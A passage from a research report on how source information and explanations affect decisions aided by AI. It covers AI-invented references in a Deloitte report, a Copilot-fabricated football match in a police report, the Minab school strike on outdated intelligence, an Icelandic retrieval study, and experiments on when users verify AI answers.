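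Directive 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how strong the basis for the judgement is. It ties "likely" or "probable" to a chance of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" to 80 to 95 percent. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence that a river is probably passable. To stop readers confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A system's single certainty score combines them, so a planner told only that a model is "70 percent certain" can't tell whether more reconnaissance would help.

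These rules suit readers who cannot check sources themselves. A commander in a briefing has no time to open the survey, and secrecy may keep a planner from seeing an informant's original report. The descriptor gives them the judgement of someone who knows the source, and a planner with ten spare minutes can use the summary statement to choose which source to check first. But the directives are requirements for writers and do not prove that readers decide better. An experiment could test whether they do by attaching either a bare link or a full descriptor to the same weak source and counting how many planners send someone to look at the river.

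A language model could fill in some of these entries from a document's own records, such as its date and origin. If asked to describe an informant's motives, it might well write something plausible that nobody had assessed. It would be safer for analysts to write the descriptors and for the interface to display them unchanged. Retrieval systems complicate this by cutting reports into short passages. Unless the software attaches the descriptor to every passage, the model can receive the sentence giving the depth of the ford without the note that the survey covered only half the river.

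## Decisions and reports that rested on invented or outdated sources

Missing or wrong information about sources has already contributed to failures. In 2025, a consultancy gave the Australian government a report with invented references, and a British police force used false claims to argue for barring football supporters from a match. Generative AI produced false material in both cases. In 2026, the American military hit a school in Iran after relying on old data. Generative AI's part in that strike is disputed.

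### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework applies to people who must meet obligations, such as looking for work, in return for benefits. In December 2024, the government hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the IT system behind the framework worked as intended and to suggest improvements. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the government a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report's references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the work, later released the correspondence. The list included the following:

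- Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, though she had published blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law.
- Deloitte cited an article by Carolyn Adams, complete with journal, volume, issue and page numbers. It does not appear to exist.
- Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, to support a point about building software in modules. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on benefits, which is a different subject.

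Someone who knows Crawford's work could spot the invented books, but an official reading the report for its conclusions about an IT system would have had to look them up.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. At the end of the project, staff gave AI tools the complete source list and the draft citations, and asked them to complete and format the citations in a standard style. Staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and the published summary contained errors. By this account, the tools introduced false references, including an invented book, while formatting footnotes, even though they had the source list.

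Deloitte wrote in the same letter that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologised to the department and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). Both statements can be true if the review was cursory.

The client department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI only to analyse computer code. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to the Canberra news site Region, the client department published a corrected version on 3 October that removed more than a dozen of the errors.

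Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for findings that came from studying the computer code. But if removing a reference leaves a conclusion unchanged, the conclusion did not depend on it, and the reference mainly made the report look better researched. People who add references to a finished argument do much the same thing as a language model that cites a document its answer did not depend on.

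### The case for barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

West Midlands Police cited an invented football match and misreported several real sources in its advice on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The advice went to the city's Safety Advisory Group, a council-run body that considers crowd safety. On 16 October, the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets.

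The risk of disorder was real. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, describes high-confidence intelligence about local tension and a call for some residents to "arm themselves". But the police put most weight on the visiting supporters' behaviour at a match in Amsterdam in November 2024, which the committee calls the "tipping point".

In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in a written report that the force gave the group on 24 October. The table shows five.

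| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200. They recalled mentioning 5,000 officers at an Israeli match in Paris |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
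| Maccabi supporters committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports contain one report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

An interviewee from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee did not identify those claims, so outsiders can't tell which errors came from AI and which from people. The figure of 5,000 officers may well be a human mistake from a video call with the Dutch police. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email.

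The invented match first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group advised barring the supporters, so it did not influence that advice. It could have influenced whether the ban stayed in place, since the group's chair had promised to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". But the sentence Cooke quotes gives only an opponent, a competition and a date, which hardly supports a ban. The exaggerations about Amsterdam mattered more, and some had already appeared in a police commander's letter of 10 October, before the decision.

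The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but not everything in the report passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the report. Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. Officers who expected trouble from Maccabi supporters had little reason to question claims that fitted that expectation. This resembles the Dutch experiment in which officers trusted advice more when it agreed with them, though the claims here were matters of fact.

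The errors surfaced because *The Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it. The AI's role emerged later. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI and that the West Ham error came from a Google search. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that he corrected this on 14 January 2026. When he spoke to MPs, he had not known, or had not established, how the sentence got into one of the force's most scrutinised documents.

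The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, and the police conduct watchdog is investigating Guildford and three others for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report, published that September, recommends quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence. It also recommends that advisory groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify whatever AI generates. Those rules would have caught the West Ham match if staff had followed them, but they would not apply to a number that an officer misheard on a video call.

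### What the Maven Smart System does

The American military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, brings together information that staff would otherwise have to collect from many places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley described three functions:

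1. It collects information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, and combines it into a shared picture of the battlefield.
2. It identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a given target.
3. It generates courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

Kahn and colleagues add that Maven helps identify targets using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

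American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, though staff could have prepared many of those strikes in advance. Earlier reports, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said a version of Anthropic's Claude embedded in Maven had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similar numbers don't prove that American forces struck the targets Claude suggested.

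Combining sources does not verify them. If a database lists a building as part of a naval base, Maven can place that label on a map beside drone footage taken that morning. The label then looks as current as the footage, even if nobody has checked it for ten years.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Later American reports estimated that at least 120 children died. The apparent target was the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base beside the school. The school building had once been part of that base.

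Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause. A preliminary military investigation found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, people familiar with the investigation told The New York Times (2026) in March. According to the legal website Just Security, by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, the watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Public satellite images showed all this, yet the agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. The officers reportedly did not check the label against current images.

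An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems weren't connected, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The failure was therefore partly one of retrieval, since the military held the evidence that contradicted the label but the targeting process did not retrieve it.

The reports about software warnings are harder to reconcile. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated prompts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Bloomberg reported that Maven did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, although some Central Command staff had expected it to. Both reports could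 be accurate, since the platform CNN described may not be Maven.

They also suggest different remedies. If officials dismissed warnings, clearer warnings would not have helped unless a rule required someone to act on them. If staff assumed the data were sound because they saw no warning, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, in which users fail to act because the system gave no alert. Showing staff when someone last checked the building could have prevented it.

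*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a politically partisan newsletter, summarises the Bloomberg findings. Its headline goes further than its text, in which officials involved in the unreleased review name flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

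Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human error, and Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, thinks outdated intelligence was more likely responsible than AI. These accounts are closer to Bloomberg's than the headlines make them seem, because relying too much on a system is also a human error. A person working from the same database could have made the same mistake without AI. AI may still have contributed by letting a small staff process more targets than they could check, which is plausible but unproven.

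By September 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. Lawmakers had demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of an independent review in April, and Central Command had held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026). An official told KEYT that the delay reflected failures at several layers going back years. Without the findings, outsiders can't establish whether Maven or a language model inside it proposed the building as a target, or whether officers took it from an older list. It is also unclear whether the officers' screens showed the age of the data.

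At a congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and the military ethicist Joseph Chapa asked whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An audit of the Minab strike would need a record of what each officer saw and opened, as well as who approved the target.

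The clearest reported change so far is a function that Palantir has since added to Maven, according to Erfan's summary. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Adding this safeguard is not an admission of fault. Staff now have more reason to assume that the system will catch stale data, so they will need to know how often it fails to.

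### Which check would expose which error

The three incidents include sources that do not exist, real sources that do not support the claim, and outdated sources. The table shows what each of three checks would do.

| | Working link to the source | Date and quality mark | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source does not exist** (Crawford's two books) | Exposes the error: there is nothing to open | Little help, since a model can invent a date too | Also exposes it, for example a library catalogue |
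| **Source does not support the claim** (the Amsterdam canal) | Exposes the error if someone reads the passage | Little help, since the source may be recent and reliable | Useful if the reader can't open the original |
| **Source is out of date** (the Minab building) | Does not expose the error: the record matches the claim | Shows that somebody should check again | Exposes the error, for example a recent satellite image |

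Readers need more than a visible reference to check that a source exists. Deloitte's footnotes were visible and gave exact page numbers, but readers had to look for the books themselves. A link straight to the document or its catalogue entry makes a missing source obvious, and software can test the link before anyone reads the report. But the audits of language models' citations showed that missing sources are the smaller part of the problem.

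A link to a real source helps only if it leads to the right passage and somebody reads it. West Midlands Police had already reviewed the official Dutch reports that contradict the claim about the river. If each claim had been linked to a page of those reports, a colleague could have found that error within minutes, and the claim about the West Ham match would have stood out because there was no page to link to.

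When intelligence is old, opening the source can give an officer false confidence. An officer who opened the database entry for Minab would have found a record from the government's own intelligence agency that agreed with the target list, and might reasonably have felt surer. The officer needed the date when someone last observed the building, which can be much older than the date on the file. If a clerk copies a 2012 observation into a new record in 2025, the file date is 2025 but the information is 13 years old. Under American rules for intelligence reports, analysts are already supposed to describe such limits.

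An old date is only a reason to check an entry again. Most buildings on a naval base are probably still part of it ten years later, so warnings on every old entry would usually be false alarms, and officers would learn to dismiss them. A rule requiring a recent image from a separate source before anyone approves a strike does not depend on officers noticing a warning.

The second source must also be independent, so another database that had copied the agency's label would not count. The analyst's 2019 note was independent because it came from a fresh look at the site. Even if the systems had been connected, the software would have found the note only if it had searched for evidence against the label as well as for it.

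### Restricting a system to vetted sources

An agency can restrict its system to answering from documents that staff have approved, instead of checking sources afterwards. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but independent Icelandic service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to relaunch before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks.

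The researchers used a language model to write 287 questions on the referendum debate. The service's AI answered each question twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once from a web search. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated them since.

Five reviewers then scored the answers on seven yes/no criteria, such as accuracy, and flagged any cited source they thought unfit. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were students with a background in European affairs, one of them an undergraduate. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers and flagged 128 sources.

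| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Sources flagged | 18 | 110 |
| Reasons a reviewer could give | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Accurate, where it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

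The gap between 6 and 35 percent is hard to interpret because the two figures measure different faults. Reviewers could flag a vetted article only for being outdated, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant, so the study can't show how many web pages were out of date. The 6 percent is also calculated across all answers, including many that told the user little. If all the flagged sources were in the roughly half of answers that addressed the question, the rate for those answers would be about 13 percent.

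The 35 percent figure is still useful on its own. Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about one in ten of those sources, so a reader who opened one link at random would usually find nothing wrong. The flags are individual opinions, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers. In many of the written comments, reviewers objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces or second-hand reports where an original was available. Only six of 77 comments mentioned a broken link, so checking for broken links would have missed nearly all of these problems.

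The system lost almost half of its coverage when it was restricted to vetted articles. Reviewers assessed both versions on 179 questions. Only the web version answered 82 of them, and only the vetted version answered eight. When the vetted articles lacked the necessary information, the answer usually included a statement to that effect. Of the evaluations that marked a vetted answer as not addressing the question, 87 percent were of answers with such a statement.

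Combining the rates gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 questions (rounded).

| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, and publishable with minor edits | 42 | 66 |
| Answered, but not good enough to publish | 6 | 26 |
| Not answered | 52 | 9 |

Web search gives 24 more good answers and 20 more poor ones. Whether it is the better choice depends on how people use the answers. A citizen who gets no answer can look elsewhere, and an editor can discard poor answers before publication. But a caseworker under time pressure may act on a poor answer, so a reply that the files do not cover the question is much safer. The study can't show how users would respond, because it measured reviewers' opinions of the answers and sources, and nobody used them to make a decision.

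Readers could not easily have picked out the web answers with weak sources. Reviewers judged that 73 percent of answers with a flagged source read well in Icelandic, compared with 83 percent of the others. Because this difference is not statistically significant, Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency "carries no signal" about the sources. That is a little too strong, since answers with flagged sources also scored slightly lower for staying on topic, answering the question and avoiding invented facts. There may be a faint signal, but it is far too weak to replace checking the sources.

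Asking a model to prefer good sources is much less effective than restricting it to them. The instructions for web search already included a list of trusted sites, but only 21 percent of citations went to those sites. When the researchers removed the list in a separate test, the share fell to 12 percent. Unlisted sites may also be reliable, so these figures measure how well the model followed the instructions rather than the quality of its sources. But the result fits Deloitte's experience, where the AI tools had a complete source list and still produced false references.

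Small technical changes also affected which sources the system cited. In the main study, the web version never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. In the separate test, which used nearly the same instructions but a different format for listing citations, it cited the broadcaster 50 times whether or not the list was present. An agency that checks its system's sources only before launch can't assume the results will hold after an update.

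Vetting sources would have kept Crawford's nonexistent books and the West Ham match out of an answer if the software had enforced it. It would not have helped in Minab, where the wrong label came from an official database that officers had good reason to treat as vetted. Outdated entries are harder to catch than missing ones, because a model can flag that it found no article, but an outdated entry leads to a confident answer. Web search could help as a check on the vetted source. The school had been online for years, so a search for the location might have given officers a reason to recheck the label.

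## When an explanation lets the user check the answer

Staff given a source still have to decide whether checking it is worth the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) hypothesises that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that verifying must take less effort than solving the problem alone. Fok and Weld think this explains why experiments on explanations disagree so often. For a single decision, they consider it much less important that the explanation accurately reflects how the AI reached its answer.

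Their main example is a maze. A person has to say whether any path leads to the exit, and an AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails, so the two together can beat either one alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that anyone can check quickly, even though nobody knows a fast general way to find them.

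Factual questions about a long file are similar when the file is trustworthy. Finding the sentence that answers the question may take an hour, but reading it takes a minute. The hypothesis predicts little benefit for forecasts, such as whether someone will reoffend, because nothing on the screen can confirm them. A list of weighted factors can at most expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Such faults are rare, since an AI often errs for a believable reason. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the user to reject the answer.

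Even when a check can confirm an answer, failing it may not prove the answer wrong. A path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit, and a link to the wrong page does not prove that the file lacks the evidence. A path to one exit also hardly helps a user who needs to know which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld suggest that the user would need the shortest path to each. A planner comparing three courses of action has the same problem if the system gives sources only for the one it recommends.

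Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the AI's answer with a confidence score was enough, without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, using results that were already published, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classed written reasons for answers about long documents as unverifiable in one experiment but verifiable in another, where the explanations were interactive.

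The cases in government, policing and defence fit the hypothesis as far as they go.

| Case | What users could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with links (Kim and colleagues) | The answer, by opening a page | People followed fewer wrong answers |
| One-line reasons for Dutch police officers | Parts of the reason, but not where the suspects would go | No clear change in trust |
| Percentages for each factor in choosing a patrol hotspot | Not the percentages | No better choices |
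| Source data for Israeli strike recommendations | Nothing beyond the text on the screen | Preference for human advice disappeared; nobody reported whether decisions improved |
| Asylum summaries without references | The summary, by searching the transcript | No detected change in quality, in a small trial |

Only the first and third cases scored people's choices against known answers, so the table illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

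### Pooled experiments

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by expressing each result in standard deviations, usually as a statistic called Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The standard reference, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles to isolate what explanations add. The newest, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found those papers and extracted the data.

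| | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Role of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 (370 effect sizes) | +0.64 | −0.23 | No significant difference |
| Haag, 2026 | +0.52, with explanations | Not pooled | +0.09 over AI without explanations |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 (1,955 effect sizes) | +0.53 | −0.35 | Larger gains over people alone |

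AI help usually makes people better at a task, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of them is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the same researchers tested people on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Someone who knows birds can check the AI's answer at a glance, so expertise may work as a quick form of verification.

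Haag makes the most direct comparison, between AI with explanations and AI without them. The effect was 0.09, or about one percentage point if people's accuracy scores typically vary by 10 points. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, it fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag found no clear difference between three kinds of explanation: weighted factors, similar past cases, and changes to the input that would have altered the answer. None of these is a link to a source document, so the analysis provides little evidence about citations.

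The 2026 finding that explanations were associated with larger gains (p = 0.002) is harder to interpret. It comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for testing many factors. The gains are also relative to people working alone, so an explanation that merely persuades people to follow an accurate AI would produce the same result.

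Explanations also have little effect on trust on average. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between the two, so explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

### Persuasive reasons for predictions nobody can check

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether better-written explanations would help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prediction came alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

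The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. They took longest to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

Fok and Weld would expect this, because a reader could confirm a student's study hours from the table and still not know whether she passed.

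### Explanations that help without a check

Feedback may be another route to better decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help if people can learn from experience when the AI is reliable.

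That is plausible, but no experiment in the set varied only feedback. Marusich's participants also got feedback after every answer, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. Twenty answers may be too few to learn from, and officials often get less feedback than that.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It reports two experiments in which experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively, even though the explanation did not let them verify any particular answer. This does not refute Fok and Weld, who limit their claim to explanations of individual recommendations, but it suggests that an hour of training on how a system works could help users more than an explanation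 of every output.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) object to the hypothesis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, arguing that an explanation can help without revealing the answer if it leads people to make better use of what they know. For example, a warning that the AI does badly on handwritten documents does not verify any answer, but it may help a caseworker decide when to read the original.

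In their re-analysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words, which can't help people check the answer, raised it by 7. But these gains are relative to the same task without highlights, whereas Fok and Weld ask whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They already accept that explanations of any quality can raise accuracy by making people trust an AI that is better than they are.

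### When checking is worth the effort

A simple inequality describes the choice. A user checks an answer when

**q·d·L > c**

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance of an error, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the verification cost.

Suppose a summary of an asylum interview states that the police detained the applicant once. The caseworker thinks there is a 15 percent chance that this is wrong and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that checking would reveal the mistake. The caseworker would spend ten hours to avoid a wrong decision, so L is 600 minutes. Checking is therefore worth 0.15 × 0.8 × 600 = 72 minutes. Reading the 50-page transcript takes 50 minutes at a page a minute, so the caseworker reads it.

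Now suppose the summary has a citation, which makes it look more reliable and lowers q to 8 percent.

| What the caseworker sees | Value of checking (q·d·L) | Cost of checking (c) | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 72 minutes | 50 minutes | Yes |
| Summary that cites a long section of the transcript | 38 minutes | 40 minutes | No |
| Summary with a link to the exact passage | 38 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

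The vague citation stops the caseworker from checking because it lowers their suspicion by almost half but saves only ten minutes of reading. A citation can stop someone who would otherwise have checked only if it lowers q by a larger proportion than c. To stop the caseworker from checking, the exact link would have to lower q to about 0.4 percent. A caseworker who has opened hundreds of correct links might well become that confident.

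A link can also replace a more thorough check. Suppose that 15 percent of summaries contain a serious mistake, often an omission. Reading the whole transcript takes 50 minutes and finds 80 percent of these mistakes, while opening the links takes two minutes and finds 30 percent. Opening the links is worth 27 minutes, far more than the time it takes. Reading the transcript as well would find another 50 percent of the mistakes, but that is worth only 45 minutes, less than the time it takes. A caseworker who compares these figures will open the links and stop there. Serious mistakes would then remain in 10.5 percent of summaries, compared with 3 percent if the caseworker had read the transcript.

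The loss from a wrong decision, L, also differs between the caseworker and the applicant. A wrongful refusal may lead to an awkward review for the caseworker but do far more harm to the applicant, so an agency should expect caseworkers to check less than applicants would want.

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice, though. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. The person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by what the user could reasonably have expected at the time, not by the outcome.

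*Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a related model in which users choose how long to check. It predicts that a more accurate AI will not reduce the share of mistakes that get through, as long as checking is still worthwhile and users know the true error rate. They simply check less. This follows if s minutes of checking find an error with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how quickly checking works. The user stops when another minute of checking is worth exactly one minute:

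α·q·L·e^(−αs) = 1

The share of answers with an undetected error, q·e^(−αs), must therefore equal 1/(αL), which does not depend on the AI's error rate q. With L = 600 and α = 0.1, about 1.7 percent of answers contain an undetected error whether the AI errs 10 percent of the time or 5 percent. The user checks for 18 minutes in the first case and 11 in the second. If a better link raises α to 0.5, the user of an AI that errs 5 percent of the time needs to check for only about five minutes, and undetected errors fall to 0.3 percent. An agency would therefore gain more safety from output that is easier to check than from a moderately more accurate model. The paper did not test this prediction, and it tested two others only on AI reviewers, so a trial with people is needed.

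People describe their own behaviour similarly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51 percent said they did so selectively, and 11 percent said they never did. One participant wrote that they checked more when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew less about the subject. The 38 percent figure is probably too high, given how rarely people opened links in Kim's experiment.

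### Effort and reliance in mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in this way. In five experiments with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers changed one part of the bargain at a time:

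- **Difficulty of the task.** Drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, where people could solve the problem themselves with less effort.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation.
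- **Visibility of the mistake.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed a wrong answer.
- **Reward.** Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend, which designers can influence. But every wrong path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could find the mistake. When a language model makes a wrong recommendation, its explanation may contain no visible mistake.

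In later work with documents, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people judge AI answers with the full PDF alone, with passages retrieved from it, or with an explanation by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. Compared with the PDF alone, the explanation made people rely on the AI more and trust it more, while the passages made them rely on it less. In the inequality, both lowered c, but the explanation probably also lowered q.

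When an answer was a list or a summary, however, accuracy was somewhat lower with either aid than with the full PDF. The difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people check the passages they are given and miss relevant text elsewhere.

Explanations that people can question have a similar drawback. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested interfaces that included a conversational assistant, and suggests that people overrelied more on the AI partly because of the understanding and trust they gained from explanations. But Sun reports that people in the fact-checking experiment often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

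### Making people check

An interface can ask for the user's own judgement before it shows the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs made people rely less on wrong answers but also less on right ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. When the AI is usually right, the loss from relying less on its right answers can easily cancel out the gain from relying less on its wrong ones.

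The time it takes to form a judgement before seeing the AI's also depends on the task. A police officer can choose a location on a map in seconds. A caseworker assessing a 140-page file has to read it first, and by then hardly needs the AI's summary. If an agency is going to have staff make independent judgements anyway, it could combine them with the AI's instead of treating the AI as an adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours this approach, but notes that readily accepting advice can work better when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

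Requiring users to open a source may not help much. None of the experiments described so far required it, but even Kim's participants who chose to open a link still followed most of the wrong answers, and people who click only because they must will probably read less carefully. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests designing the task so that users can't complete it by copying the AI. For example, an interface might ask for the date on the hospital letter, which appears nowhere else. The same paper's model predicts that a stated error rate will lose its effect if users rarely meet an error, so a permanent warning label is a weak substitute for this kind of task.

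Compulsory checks also use up the time the system saves. The asylum summaries saved 23 minutes per case in the pilot, and twelve checks of two minutes each would take 24. An agency could require checks only on the statements that would change the decision, although someone would have to identify them. *VArify* (2026) points out that designs which make people pause encourage reflection but do not show them where the mistake is.

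Showing contrary evidence deals with that problem more directly. Fok and Weld describe systems that present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The results so far are discouraging. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Among those who saw explanations for both answers, accuracy did not change for book reviews and fell by 2 points for beer reviews.

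A short review is a poor test of whether contrary evidence helps, because people can read the whole review themselves. Such evidence should help more when it is on page 97 of a file or in a database that the officer would never have opened. However, a system told to argue against every recommendation will also produce arguments against the right ones.

### How much an explanation could add at best

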